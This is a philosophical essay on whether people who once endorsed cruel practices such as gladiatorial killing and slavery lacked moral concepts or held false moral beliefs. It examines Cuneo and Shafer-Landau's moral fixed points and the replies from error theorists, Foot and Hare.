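# Did Past Endorsers of Cruelty Lack Moral Concepts or Hold False Moral Beliefs?

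## The question and the concepts it needs

Many people in the past approved of gladiatorial killing, public torture, slavery and other practices that almost everyone now regards as plainly cruel. Philosophers disagree about what was wrong with their thinking. Some think these people lacked the concept of moral wrongness, or grasped it too weakly to apply it reliably. Others think they had the same concept that people have today but held false beliefs about which acts were wrong, much as someone can know what a planet is and be mistaken about how many there are. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

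The Roman philosopher Seneca, in *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, described a midday show at which men without armour killed one another, and imagined a spectator defending it on the grounds that the victim was a highway robber who had killed a man. In Paris in 1757, executioners took about four hours to kill Robert-François Damiens, who had tried to assassinate Louis XV. Two women who watched from a window told Giacomo Casanova that they could not pity "such a monster" because they loved the king so much, according to a passage from his memoirs printed in Cabinet (2012). In the speech *Slavery a Positive Good*, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good".

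The dispute is about endorsers, meaning people who approved of a cruel practice rather than only attending, enjoying or tolerating it. Calhoun clearly qualifies, and so does the spectator Seneca invented. The two women are a doubtful case, because feeling no pity is different from approving, and Casanova wrote that he only pretended to believe them.

### Having a concept and being mistaken with it

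The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. To believe that whales are fish, a person needs the concepts of a whale and a fish. A toddler who repeats the word "fish" from a picture book, without connecting it to anything, lacks the concept. An older child who applies it to trout and cod, but also to ducks and rowing boats, has the concept and grasps it badly. A merchant who sorts trout, cod and herring correctly, and knows that fish breathe through gills, may assume that whales do too. He understands the concept of a fish as well as most people, but his belief that whales are fish is false, and he will probably give it up when someone tells him that whales have lungs.

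People who seem to hold a false belief may also be using a familiar word for a different concept and saying something true. In New York in 1818, an inspector of fish oil, James Maurice, demanded fees on three casks of whale oil. The merchant Samuel Judd refused to pay because, he said, whales are not fish. A distinguished naturalist testified for Judd, but the jury found for the inspector. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, point out that the jurors did not question that whales are mammals. They used "fish" in a sense then common, roughly for sea creatures, though not oysters. On this reading, the jurors and the naturalist used the same word for different concepts, and what the jurors said was true.

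The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected to this reading. He argued that a substantive disagreement requires some proposition that one party affirms and the other denies. If the jurors and the naturalist meant different things by "fish", there was no such proposition, yet everyone in the courtroom seemed to be disagreeing about something. Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, replied that they did disagree, about what the legislature had meant by "fish oil".

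Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña compare the words "dead" and "fruit" to explain why people are drawn to both answers. Doctors once pronounced patients dead whom they could have revived. They were mistaken, even though they followed the accepted signs of death, because speakers have always used "dead" for a real and irreversible condition, whatever signs they went by. "Fruit" has more than one correct use. A botanist classes tomatoes as fruit, and a cook who keeps them out of the fruit salad makes no mistake. If "wrong" works like "dead", a past endorser who called slavery right was mistaken about the same thing that people discuss today, but if it works like "fruit", the endorser may have been talking about something else.

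Conceptual incompetence means lacking a concept, or grasping it too poorly to apply it reliably. A false moral belief is a mistaken moral judgement made with concepts the person possesses and understands. The line between a poor grasp and a false belief depends partly on what it is to possess a concept, which philosophers disagree about. Some hold that possession is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On that view, someone who sorts cases badly enough lacks the concept, and a person who sees nothing wrong in killing captives for sport seems to sort right from wrong very badly. Fodor rejected this view in *Having Concepts*. He held that having the concept of a cat is being able to think about cats as such, and that skill at recognising them is a separate matter. On his account, to have the concept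 of wrongness, an endorser of cruelty would only need to be able to wonder whether something was wrong.

Many theorists also require that anyone who has a concept be able to recombine it freely with others, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as the generality constraint. A slaveholder who can think that theft is wrong, and can think about whipping a slave, can also consider the thought that whipping a slave is wrong, even if he rejects it. Possession of a moral concept is therefore fairly easy to establish, at least for anyone who argued about morality in writing. Competence also requires understanding the concept well enough to use it reliably across a range of cases. None of these accounts specifies how reliable that use must be, and much of the disagreement about past endorsers is about this threshold.

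### Conceptual truths and pro tanto wrongness

A conceptual truth is a proposition that is true because of the nature of the concepts that make it up. The standard example is that bachelors are unmarried. On the traditional analysis, the concept of a bachelor has the concepts "unmarried" and "man" as its parts, so nobody needs to survey bachelors to learn that they are unmarried. By contrast, people had to examine whales to learn that they have lungs. Someone who denies that whales have lungs may only lack information, but someone who sincerely insists that many bachelors have wives gives listeners reason to suspect that he does not know what a bachelor is.

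In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue that some basic moral propositions are also conceptual truths. These "moral fixed points" are propositions that any moral system for beings like humans must include, such as that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. If they are right, someone who denies a fixed point is more like someone who believes in married bachelors than someone who has never heard that whales have lungs. This view is the starting point for the charge that past endorsers of cruelty were conceptually incompetent.

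The comparison with bachelors can mislead, because some conceptual truths are hard to see. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau themselves give the example that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge, which was far from obvious before 1963. Philosophers who had equated knowledge with justified true belief were wrong about the concept of knowledge, but it would be strange to say that they lacked it. The charge that endorsers lacked moral concepts therefore needs a second premise, that the wrongness of such killing is too evident for a competent person to miss.

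Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also deliberately state the fixed points about wrongness in a weak form. They describe the acts in question as *pro tanto* wrong, which means wrong so far as they go, though other considerations may outweigh the wrongness. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is pro tanto wrong, but breaking it to drive an injured stranger to hospital may still be right. This matters for the historical cases because the women at the window could have granted that tearing a man apart is pro tanto wrong and held that his attack on the king outweighed the wrongness. That view would be appalling, but it would not contradict any proposition about pro tanto wrongness.

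### Thin concepts, thick concepts and restricted scope

"Wrong" is a thin concept because it evaluates an act but describes almost nothing about it. "Cruel" is thick: it condemns an act and describes it as involving suffering and a certain attitude towards suffering. The labels go back to the philosopher Bernard Williams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that thick concepts are often specific to a culture. Different societies may have distinct concepts of courage, and some may have no such concept. "Chaste" belongs to a particular kind of sexual morality.

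It is thus fairly plausible that a past society lacked some thick concept that people now rely on, but much less plausible that it had no thin concept of wrongness. Rome, however, did not lack the thick concept of cruelty. Seneca complained of coming home from the games "more cruel and inhuman", so at least one educated Roman had it.

Declining to apply a thick concept is weak evidence that a person lacks it. Someone may agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to call it lewd because they reject the sexual morality that goes with the word. An endorser who would not call a flogging cruel might likewise have fully understood the word but refused the condemnation it carries.

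Restricted scope is a different failing, in which someone applies a moral concept to some people but leaves out others, such as slaves, convicts or captives. For example, a slaveholder might have thought it wrong to separate a white child from its mother but seen nothing wrong with selling a slave's child. He would be applying "wrong" well, but only within a limited group of people.

Philosophers can describe that edge in more than one way. Perhaps he has false beliefs about the people outside it, for example that slaves hardly grieve. Perhaps he knows that they grieve but has the false moral belief that their grief does not matter. Or perhaps his word "wrong" expresses a narrower concept, something like "wrong to do to one of us". Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña's discussion of "human being" counts somewhat against the last description. They group the term with "dead" rather than "fruit", and hold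 that no past or present use that excludes members of some races is acceptable, whatever beliefs its users associated with it. Their point concerns one noun and may not carry over to "wrong", but it does show that a restriction can be systematic, shared by a whole community, and still be an error about the common subject.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

With these terms in hand, the problem that past endorsers raise takes the form of an inconsistency. Each of the following has something going for it:

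1. Rejecting a basic moral truth shows conceptual incompetence.
2. Past endorsers of cruelty rejected basic moral truths.
3. Past endorsers of cruelty were competent with moral concepts.

Three claims cannot all be true: rejecting basic moral truths shows incompetence with moral concepts, past endorsers of cruelty rejected such truths, and those endorsers were competent with moral concepts. The first two imply that the third is false, so anyone who takes a position on past endorsers has to reject at least one of the three.

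One answer is that people who are competent with moral concepts can still reject basic moral truths. On this view, Calhoun understood "good" and "evil" as well as his opponents did but was wrong about slavery. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer argue for a related claim, that error theorists are not conceptually deficient even though they deny every fixed point. Error theorists hold that nothing is morally right or wrong because moral claims presuppose properties that do not exist. Anyone who holds that competent people can reject basic moral truths has to say how far a person's moral judgements can stray before it stops making sense to treat them as judgements about right and wrong.

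Another answer is that the endorsers never rejected the basic moral truths. The truths that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list include conditions, and an endorser can dispute whether those conditions are met. Seneca's spectator says that the dead man was a robber, so the killing was punishment and not recreation. One of the fixed points is that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on people simply because of their physical appearance. Calhoun described the two races as differing in colour and other physical respects "as well as intellectual", and could have said that appearance was not his reason. This answer depends on the historical record, and some of the defences justify less than they seem to. Seneca replied that the robber may have deserved to die, but asked what the spectator had done to deserve to watch. The robber's crime might justify executing him, but it doesn't justify making the execution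 a lunchtime entertainment.

The remaining answer is that the endorsers were not competent, which is hard to accept because many of them seem so fluent. In the same speech Calhoun claimed for the South an equal share of "virtue, intelligence, patriotism, courage, disinterestedness", and nothing in that list suggests he had trouble with moral vocabulary. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can partly answer this difficulty because they speak of conceptual *deficiency*, which is broader than incompetence and also covers people who grasp a concept but fail to acknowledge what it plainly implies. A fluent slaveholder could be deficient in that sense. But the broader the term becomes, the closer this answer comes to saying that he had the concept and made a bad mistake with it.

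Restricted scope does not settle which answer is right. Someone who left slaves out might have had a confused concept of wrongness, held a false belief about slaves, or accepted that killing a "fellow person" for fun is wrong but denied that a slave was one. The right answer may also differ between people, such as the crowd at the arena and the senator with a prepared speech.

### Who counts as a dissenter

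The choice matters because a competent speaker who is mistaken disagrees with people today, while an incompetent speaker does not, or not fully. If a child thinks that "prime" means "large" and says that 100 is a prime number, the child isn't disagreeing with mathematicians about arithmetic and gives them no reason to doubt their views. But if a trained mathematician rejected a theorem, her colleagues would want to know why.

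Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use this difference to answer a familiar argument against objective moral truth, or against anyone's claim to know it, that starts from deep and persistent moral disagreement. They reply that only disagreement among competent people matters, and that people who reject the fixed points are not fully competent. If so, the views of past endorsers of cruelty don't support the argument. But if past endorsers were competent and mistaken, their views do support it, and a defender of moral knowledge must explain how so many capable people went wrong and why people today should trust themselves to have done better. Whether past endorsers lacked moral concepts or held false beliefs also affects how much it makes sense to blame them.

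Past endorsers of cruelty can legitimately be left out when counting how far competent people agree only if there is evidence of their incompetence apart from the disputed verdicts. If the only reason to think Calhoun failed to grasp wrongness is that he approved of slavery, then competent people agree about slavery by definition, and their agreement is not evidence of anything. The useful signs of competence are whether an endorser applied "wrong" and "cruel" correctly in other cases, offered justifications for practices that seemed to need them, and understood what the critics of his own day were objecting to.

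## The argument that rejecting a basic moral truth shows a conceptual deficiency

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau wrote about the moral fixed points to defend moral nonnaturalism, the view that there are objective moral truths and that natural facts alone do not make them true. They mention past endorsers of cruelty only in passing. The charge of conceptual deficiency follows from their theory of concepts, so whether it applies to a Roman who approved of the games depends on the details of that theory.

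### How concepts could make a moral claim true

On this theory, concepts are abstract ways of thinking about things. People share them, much as they share the number seven, and they would exist even if nobody used them. Each concept has an essence, which determines what it applies to. A proposition of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth if it is part of the essence of the concept F that, necessarily, anything that satisfies x also satisfies F. The fixed point about killing is that recreational slaughter of a fellow person is wrong. If this is a conceptual truth, the essence of the concept of wrongness guarantees that every such killing is wrong.

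This account does not depend on how people use the word "wrong". A whole society could share the concept of wrongness and overlook one of its implications, just as every living mathematician might overlook a consequence of the definition of a prime number. So the Romans could have been conceptually deficient even if they all agreed. That would be harder to say if a concept were only a community's habits of speech.

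The fixed points hold only for beings like humans in a world like this one. Such beings are mortal and embodied, feel pain, have some sympathy for one another and can reason at least a little. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine a world in which people come back to life soon after being killed, and allow that killing might not be even pro tanto wrong there. The fixed points still apply to the Romans, who were mortal like other humans.

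The argument does raise a puzzle about how so thin a concept as wrongness could concern human bodies and pains. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer it with the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between what belongs to a thing's nature directly and what belongs to it at one or more removes. For example, containing Socrates belongs directly to the nature of the set whose only member is Socrates. If being a man belongs to the nature of Socrates, then containing a man belongs to the nature of the set at one remove. The concept of wrongness is linked to humans in the same way. It applies only to what rational agents do, rational agents are beings that can form and carry out intentions, and ordinary humans, who are mortal and can suffer, are beings of that kind. This chain explains how "wrong" could concern creatures like humans, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concede that it does not establish that killing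 for recreation is wrong. They rely on indirect evidence for that verdict.

### The four marks

The evidence consists of four "marks" that suggest a proposition is a conceptual truth. First, if the proposition is true, it is necessarily true. Second, it has framework status, meaning it helps fix what counts as the subject matter. For example, someone who discusses theology but denies that God is perfect is probably not using the usual concept of God. Third, denying the proposition tends to bewilder people who are competent with the concepts. Fourth, people can know it simply by understanding those concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim that the marks give good reason to think a proposition is a conceptual truth, not that a proposition with all four must be one.

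To illustrate the bewilderment, they cite Sharon Street, a prominent critic of moral realism, who wrote that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong. Most readers will agree. But this mark is of limited use as evidence about the Romans, because it counts only the reactions of conceptually competent people. If a Roman heard someone deny that the arena killings were wrong and found nothing odd in it, we couldn't tell from his reaction whether he was a counterexample or was incompetent with the concept.

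The bewilderment may also have an emotional source. Evers and Streumer point out that error theorists can accept all four marks in some form and explain the bewilderment by how hard it is emotionally to believe that nothing is wrong. Modern reactions to the arena could have a similar explanation. A person who hears someone praise the killing of captives may feel horror, which differs from the puzzlement that "some bachelors are married" produces, though the two are probably hard to separate in practice.

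Framework status is a better argument against some people than others. According to the 2014 article, a body of norms counts as a moral system only if it includes a sufficiently wide range of the fixed points. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, defends a similar definition, on which a moral system must include "almost all" of certain fixed points. Someone who rejects every fixed point has no moral system on either definition. But a Roman who keeps his promises, is grateful to his benefactors, thinks he should help a neighbour in distress, and goes wrong only about the arena does have one, though it has a terrible gap. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau still hold that each fixed point is individually true by the essence of its concepts, but framework status does little to support that stronger claim.

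They also claim that the fixed points have gained "near-universal endorsement across times and cultures", which cross-cultural surveys can help test. If the claim is true, most of the people who cheered at executions accepted the fixed points and must have approved for some other reason, so few people rejected the fixed points and could be called deficient. They also hold that fully competent people cannot disagree about the fixed points, but this is true by definition if rejecting one is enough to make a person deficient.

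Defenders of this argument compare the case with the age of the Earth. Tens of millions of people think that the Earth is no more than 7,000 years old, and geologists rightly do not treat this as a reason for doubt. The comparison is fair up to a point, but geologists can identify what these people are missing without mentioning their views on the Earth's age, because most of these people know little about how rocks are dated. Anyone who charges the Romans with a conceptual deficiency similarly needs to identify what they were missing without mentioning their views on cruelty.

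### Four ways to be deficient

The main target of the charge is an imaginary nihilist, who has no strange factual beliefs but sincerely denies every fixed point. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list four things that might be the matter with him:

1. He lacks a concept, such as that of being wrong.
2. He grasps it inadequately and fails to see that it applies to some paradigm cases.
3. He has a confused grasp of it. For example, he may hold that "wrong" does not apply to acts against an out-group, such as people conquered in battle.
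4. He fails to appreciate or acknowledge what the concept manifestly implies, because of something in his psychology or situation.

The example of the conquered is close to the case of the arena, where some of the victims were prisoners of war. Including it on the list also implies a position on restricted scope. A person who thinks that morality applies only within his own community might have false beliefs about outsiders, but the list implies that his concept of wrongness is confused.

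The failure to acknowledge implications covers people as different as a philosopher impressed by J. L. Mackie's argument that objective values would be too strange to exist and Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by appealing to ardent love of his people. The philosopher Nick Zangwill had argued that someone like Göring need not be confused or abusing any concept. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau agree, but they still regard him as deficient. Göring's excuse resembles that of the two women in Paris who said they loved the king too much to pity Damiens.

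The argument is different for immoralists, who propose a rival set of supposedly moral norms, as Nietzsche sometimes did when he celebrated power and denied that compassion was a virtue. Suppose someone sincerely says that recreational slaughter is admirable. He may mean this in a non-moral sense, that the killing serves his own ends or those of his group. Then he has made no conceptual error and is not contradicting his critics about morality, although he and they may still disagree about what he has most reason to do. If he means that the killing is morally admirable, he has made a conceptual error.

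How we read a Roman's praise of the games should depend on how he talks about other things. The non-moral reading is plausible if he praises them in the terms he uses for a good dinner or a successful campaign, but not if he uses the terms he applies to an honest judge. If he is speaking morally, though, calling his mistake a conceptual error adds no new evidence. An opponent would say that he understood the word and was wrong about the games. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau prefer "conceptual error" because they already hold that the fixed point is a conceptual truth.

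They reply to the complaint that this is uncharitable by noting that almost everyone rejects immoralism anyway, and that an immoralist can be deficient in their sense while being highly intelligent and well informed about everything except morality. This reply is reasonable, and it also means that a Roman's learning or eloquence doesn't count against his being conceptually deficient unless he showed it in moral matters.

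### Five ways of approving of the games

A Roman might leave the arena in good spirits and tell a friend that the killing was a fine thing. The relevant fixed point is that slaughtering a fellow person for recreation is pro tanto wrong. Most views he might hold are consistent with it.

The Roman spectator may think that the victims were not fellow persons. Then he can accept the fixed point and deny that it applies. The strength of this defence depends on what "fellow person" means. If it means a member of one's own community, the fixed point does not cover foreigners or slaves. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau evidently mean something wider, since elsewhere they write of slaughtering "another human being just for kicks". The Roman could hardly deny that a captured Gaul was a human being. If he insisted that Gauls are not persons in the sense that matters, his mistake would concern Gauls or the concept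 of a person, not the concept of wrongness. Another spectator might say that the Gaul is a person like any other but that nothing anyone does to a defeated enemy is wrong. This second spectator does reject the fixed point, and his grasp of wrongness is confused in the way the list describes.

Or the Roman may deny that the killing was merely recreational, because he thinks of it as punishment or as a lesson in courage. Whether it was merely recreational depends on whose purpose counts. The magistrate may have paid for the show to win votes, while a spectator may have come for fun. The fixed point is about engaging in slaughter, and it is not obvious that watching and cheering amount to that. A spectator who says that the state had its reasons and that he merely enjoyed the result has not contradicted this fixed point. He may contradict a different one, that it is wrong to humiliate others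 simply for pleasure.

A third possibility is that he thinks the killing was wrong so far as it went but that some benefit, such as deterring bandits, outweighed the wrong. This view is consistent with the fixed point. His attitude to alternatives would help show whether he holds it. Someone who finds the deaths regrettable should be glad to hear of a way to deter bandits without them. If he would be disappointed, he probably didn't find them regrettable.

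He may also never have considered the matter, since people approve of many things they grew up with and have never examined. Such a man neither accepts nor rejects the fixed point, so it matters what he would say if asked about it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that competence includes a disposition to affirm the fixed points sincerely when one thinks about what they mean. An unreflective spectator might have had that disposition all his life without ever having occasion to use it.

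The last possibility is that he has thought about it, regards the victims as persons like himself, sees no purpose in the killing beyond entertainment, and denies that there was anything wrong with it. This man rejects the fixed point. The argument from the fixed points to conceptual deficiency applies directly to him and to the neighbour who exempts defeated enemies, but not to the others, however bad their reasons. We would need the Roman sources to determine which of these views actual spectators held. It would be surprising if many held the last one, because people who approve of something terrible usually have some justification for it.

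### Whether the charge differs from false belief

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call their account of deficiency "fairly capacious", and its broadest part counts failing to acknowledge a manifest implication as a deficiency. A person who is deficient only in this way may be no different from someone who holds a false moral belief. If so, calling past endorsers of cruelty conceptually deficient does not settle whether they were incompetent with moral concepts or mistaken.

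One reply to this objection is that most false moral beliefs would still not count as conceptual deficiencies. Two people who disagree about whether an inheritance tax is just can both be fully competent with the concept of justice, even though at least one of them is wrong, because neither answer is a manifest implication of that concept. The term "deficiency" would therefore apply only to errors about very evident moral matters. But if any errors belong to that class, everything past endorsers got wrong about the games does. In their case, the term only separates large, obvious errors from subtle ones, and people can make large, obvious errors with concepts they understand.

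The other is to rely on the word "manifest". An implication is manifest, in the relevant sense, if an ordinary agent should see it, but it is unclear who the ordinary agent is. If he is a modern reader, the Roman falls short. If he is a typical Roman, and typical Romans cheered, the wrongness of the games was not manifest to ordinary people at the time, and the spectator missed only what his neighbours also missed. It may well be true that all of them *should* have seen it, but that is a criticism of how they thought and does not show that they lacked a concept.

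The causes that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau offer also suggest false belief rather than a lack of concepts. They attribute the deficiencies of people who reject fixed points to bias, prejudice, irrationality, ignorance of facts and limited imagination, which are the usual explanations of false beliefs. A shopkeeper might refuse to admit that he is bankrupt even with the accounts in front of him. He can add and subtract, he knows what a debt is, and he would see at once that a rival with the same accounts was bankrupt. The natural explanation is that fear has led him into a false belief, not that his concept of bankruptcy is deficient.

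The charge also looks strained outside morality. In *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, Kyriacou argues that anyone who accepts moral fixed points because of what they explain has equal reason to accept similar ones about belief. His candidates include the claims that knowledge entails truth and that it is pro tanto irrational to believe something out of wishful thinking. Plenty of people say there is nothing wrong with believing whatever comforts you, and Hazlett, a philosopher who works on knowledge, has argued that the ordinary concept of knowledge does not require truth. If the candidates are conceptual truths, all these people are deficient in the broad sense, but few readers would conclude that Hazlett does not understand the word "know".

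The objection therefore seems to succeed against the broadest kind of conceptual deficiency, but it doesn't affect the narrower kinds. A Roman who lacked the concept of wrongness, failed to see that it covered paradigm cases, or thought it did not apply beyond the frontier would differ, at least in degree, from one who was simply mistaken. Anyone who claims that he was conceptually deficient needs evidence of one of these three conditions.

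Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can still retreat to the broad kind of deficiency. They say that a person can have moral deficiencies as well as conceptual ones, and that the conceptual one need not be fundamental. They could also discount the endorsers' opinions on the ground that biased people are poor judges. But their argument would then rely on the endorsers' bias rather than on a conceptual deficiency, and they would have to show that the endorsers were biased.

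### Why error theorists are easier to acquit

Most of the published debate about this charge concerns error theorists. They deny every fixed point, and many of them are colleagues of the philosophers who make the charge, so the charge looks implausible from the start. The arguments used to defend error theorists are much weaker when applied to a Roman who endorsed cruelty.

Evers and Streumer begin by comparing morality with religion. A Christian may think that a faith must include the claim that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. That does not make the claim a conceptual truth, because God may not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, they argue, it is not a conceptual truth that recreational slaughter is wrong, because it is not a conceptual truth that anything is wrong. At most, it is a conceptual truth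 that if anything is wrong, slaughtering a fellow person for recreation is. An error theorist can accept this and still deny that anything is wrong.

They also consider the reply that "unmarried men are bachelors" would then need the same treatment and become "if anything is a bachelor, unmarried men are". They answer that it would not, because being a bachelor requires only being an unmarried man, whereas for a recreational slaughter to be wrong, there must also be such a thing as wrongness.

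This revision protects the error theorist, who thinks nothing is wrong, but not a Roman who approves of the arena and thinks something else is wrong. Suppose he believes that it is wrong to betray a friend. That belief and the weaker claim together entail that recreational slaughter is wrong. To keep denying this, he would have to deny the weaker claim, which even the error theorist can accept.

It would be too quick to conclude from this that the Roman is conceptually deficient. Evers and Streumer say that the concepts make at most the weaker claim true, and their argument does not need it to be a conceptual truth. The main reason to think it is one is its framework status, but by that test a person can reject one or two fixed points and still have a moral system. The weaker claim does show that the Roman needs a different defence from the error theorist's.

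Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, restates his 2015 objection to the charge of conceptual deficiency. In the original version he noted that error theorists and nonnaturalists agree about what moral concepts are and disagree about whether anything in the world fits them. Error theorists therefore possess and understand the concepts. Critics can then accuse them only of missing an implication, and must supply evidence that they do. Ingram finds none in the way error theorists work. They tidy up their intuitions, look for a theory that vindicates them, revise it when it fails, and conclude that the intuitions were mistaken only when no revision succeeds. Other philosophers have come to deny free will or the reality of time in similar ways.

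A Roman at the games disagrees with modern readers about which acts are wrong, not about whether wrongness exists. Unlike the error theorist, he did not start with the intuition that the killing was wrong and give it up because he lacked a good theory. He therefore lacks the error theorist's best evidence of conceptual competence, which is a shared account of the concept and a respectable reason for refusing to apply it. But Ingram's demand for evidence still applies, because without evidence the charge against the Roman is as arbitrary as the charge against the philosopher.

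Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, tried to meet the demand by suggesting that error theorists grasp the fixed points intuitively, like most people, but resist them on reflection because of a philosophical theory. Their deficiency is thus "meta-conceptual", a failure to acknowledge what they in some sense already know. This is plausible for someone who recoils from cruelty in daily life but denies in a seminar that it is wrong. It would also fit a spectator who flinched at first and then reasoned himself out of that reaction. But it fits a cheering crowd badly, because their immediate response was apparently delight, and any doubts they had more likely came with reflection.

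Kyriacou also suggests that vicious character traits can make a person miss a moral truth, a proposal that looks more promising for crowds. Someone callous, sadistic or cold-hearted may be partly blind to the wrongness of torture. He explicitly exempts error theorists. For support, he cites psychologists and philosophers who think that psychopaths do not understand moral concepts as other people do, and may process words such as "rape" or "kill" much as they process "table" or "tree". An arena crowd can hardly have consisted of psychopaths, but people who watched killings from childhood might have become callous enough to have a milder form of this deficiency.

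This proposal has two problems as an argument for conceptual deficiency. First, a callous person may know that an act is wrong and not care. Second, callousness can lead to false beliefs as easily as to a poor grasp of concepts, so it could explain a spectator's approval on either diagnosis. For example, a spectator who has stopped noticing the victims' fear may conclude that they do not suffer much, and therefore that the show does little harm.

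The 2018 paper also contains a useful test, although Ingram devised it for a charge of dogmatism against error theorists. A critic who explains someone's behaviour by a vice should show that the person acts similarly across a suitable range of situations. A supposed trait that appears in only one kind of case is too narrow to be a trait of character, so it cannot explain the behaviour. If callousness blinded the spectators, they should also have been callous elsewhere, for example towards a neighbour's injured child. If they were tender towards the child and pitiless only towards convicts and captives, general callousness cannot explain their response. They would look more like people who applied their moral concepts well within a restricted scope.

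### What the authors have changed since 2014

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since developed the view with John Bengson. A 2023 handbook chapter, "Moral Conceptual Truths", sets out the idea that conceptual truths are true because of the essences of concepts. *The Moral Universe*, a book published the following year, makes a larger change. It still maintains that the fixed points are necessary moral truisms, and adds further examples, such as the requirement to protect one's children from lethal danger. But it now also bases the fixed points on the nature of the acts themselves. The moral status of certain types of act, they write, is part of what those acts are, not an accident. In 2014 Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had stayed officially neutral about whether there were any nonnatural moral facts, whereas the book defends moral facts as well as moral truths.

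This gives a defender of the fixed points an option that the article did not. If wrongness is part of what recreational slaughter is, a person could be mistaken about that much as people were once mistaken about what whales are. He would have a false belief about the nature of an act but no defect in his concepts. A realist could keep this half of the theory and drop the charge of conceptual deficiency. Bengson and colleagues keep the charge, since they still hold that the fixed points are conceptual truths. But they now distinguish two types of conceptual deficiency, where the article listed four, and they end their discussion of people who doubt or deny the fixed points with a plea for humility.

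The book also addresses why anyone should care about morality rather than "schmorality", its name for a rival system that leaves out the fixed points. The article had set this question aside. The book's answer is that moral requirements give people strong reasons to act, whatever they happen to want. An endorser who praised the games in a non-moral sense made no conceptual error even by the 2014 article's standards, so any criticism of him has to be that he ignored strong reasons not to support the killing.

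Some of the recent discussion concerns how people know the fixed points. The programme for Harvard University's workshop on the book, *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), included a talk by Sarah McGrath on the epistemology of the fixed points and one by Matt Bedke, who asked in his title whether moral essence is "A God of the Gaps". A Roman who reflected carefully on recreational slaughter and still approved of it would be a problem for the view that people learn it is wrong by reflecting on what it is, whether or not anyone called him conceptually deficient.

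## Whether people so mistaken could still mean "wrong"

Even if the concept of wrongness has an essence that rules out killing for recreation, a critic still has to show that a particular Roman was using that concept. He called the games right, but his Latin word may not have expressed the same concept as the English "right". Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether two speakers share a moral concept. The Roman passes most of them, though some are too easy to pass.

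### Limits on what can be a moral opinion

Philippa Foot argued in two papers of the late 1950s, *Moral Arguments* and *Moral Beliefs*, that people cannot call just anything good or wrong and still be expressing a moral opinion. If a man says clasping one's hands three times in an hour is a good action, nobody understands him until he explains how the gesture relates to human good or harm. He cannot decide for himself what counts as evidence of goodness, any more than he can decide what counts as evidence of a brain tumour.

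A Roman who called the games right because an even number of men had fought would fail this test. But one who said the games punished robbers or taught young men courage would pass, because desert, safety and virtue are recognisably moral considerations, even in a bad argument. The test therefore excludes very few of the views a spectator was likely to hold.

Foot also made a stronger claim, using the example of rudeness. Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who agrees that a remark did exactly that, but denies that it was rude, doesn't know what the word means. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, draws the general lesson that an outsider who refuses to reason from facts to moral conclusions as we do has not grasped our moral concepts. This would apply to the rare spectator who grants that the victims are people like himself and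 that they die only to amuse him, yet sees nothing wrong. But the lesson may not extend from "rude" to "wrong". "Rude" is a thick concept, and its descriptive part largely determines when it applies. With a thin concept such as "wrong", it is harder to say which facts a competent speaker must accept as enough to make an act wrong.

### Commending, and a planet with different morals

R. M. Hare thought that people could share a moral word while applying it to opposite things. *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics* (Klenk 2021) discusses his best-known example, in which a missionary visits a tribe of cannibals whose word for "good" is a general term of praise. The missionary praises gentle and compassionate people, and the cannibals praise rash and aggressive ones. If the cannibals' word simply meant "productive of maximum scalps", they would not be disagreeing with a missionary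 who said that good people collect no scalps, which Hare found absurd. He concluded that the two words share a meaning because both sides use them to commend.

On Hare's view, the Roman has the concept if he uses his word to recommend the games and to guide his own choices. That makes the concept very easy to possess. Romans also commended dinners and racehorses, so commending alone does not make an opinion moral, and Foot would add that some things cannot be commended morally without a special background. Hare's view also creates a problem for anyone who wants to say that the Roman held a false belief. As a non-cognitivist, Hare took moral judgements to express something like preferences or plans, not beliefs that describe the world. The Roman and his critic would then share a concept but disagree in their attitudes.

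Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a similar case against philosophers who do think that moral words describe the world. Their target was Richard Boyd's proposal that a moral word refers, roughly, to whatever property causally regulates its use over time. Boyd modelled this on how "water" refers. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ, and most philosophers agreed that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ. In Horgan and Timmons's version, Moral Twin Earth, the consequences of actions regulate the use of "right" on one planet, for example, and duties regulate it on the other. If Boyd is correct, travellers from the two planets who argue about what is right are using the word for different properties and do not really disagree. Yet they seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons infer that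 "right" has the same meaning on both planets.

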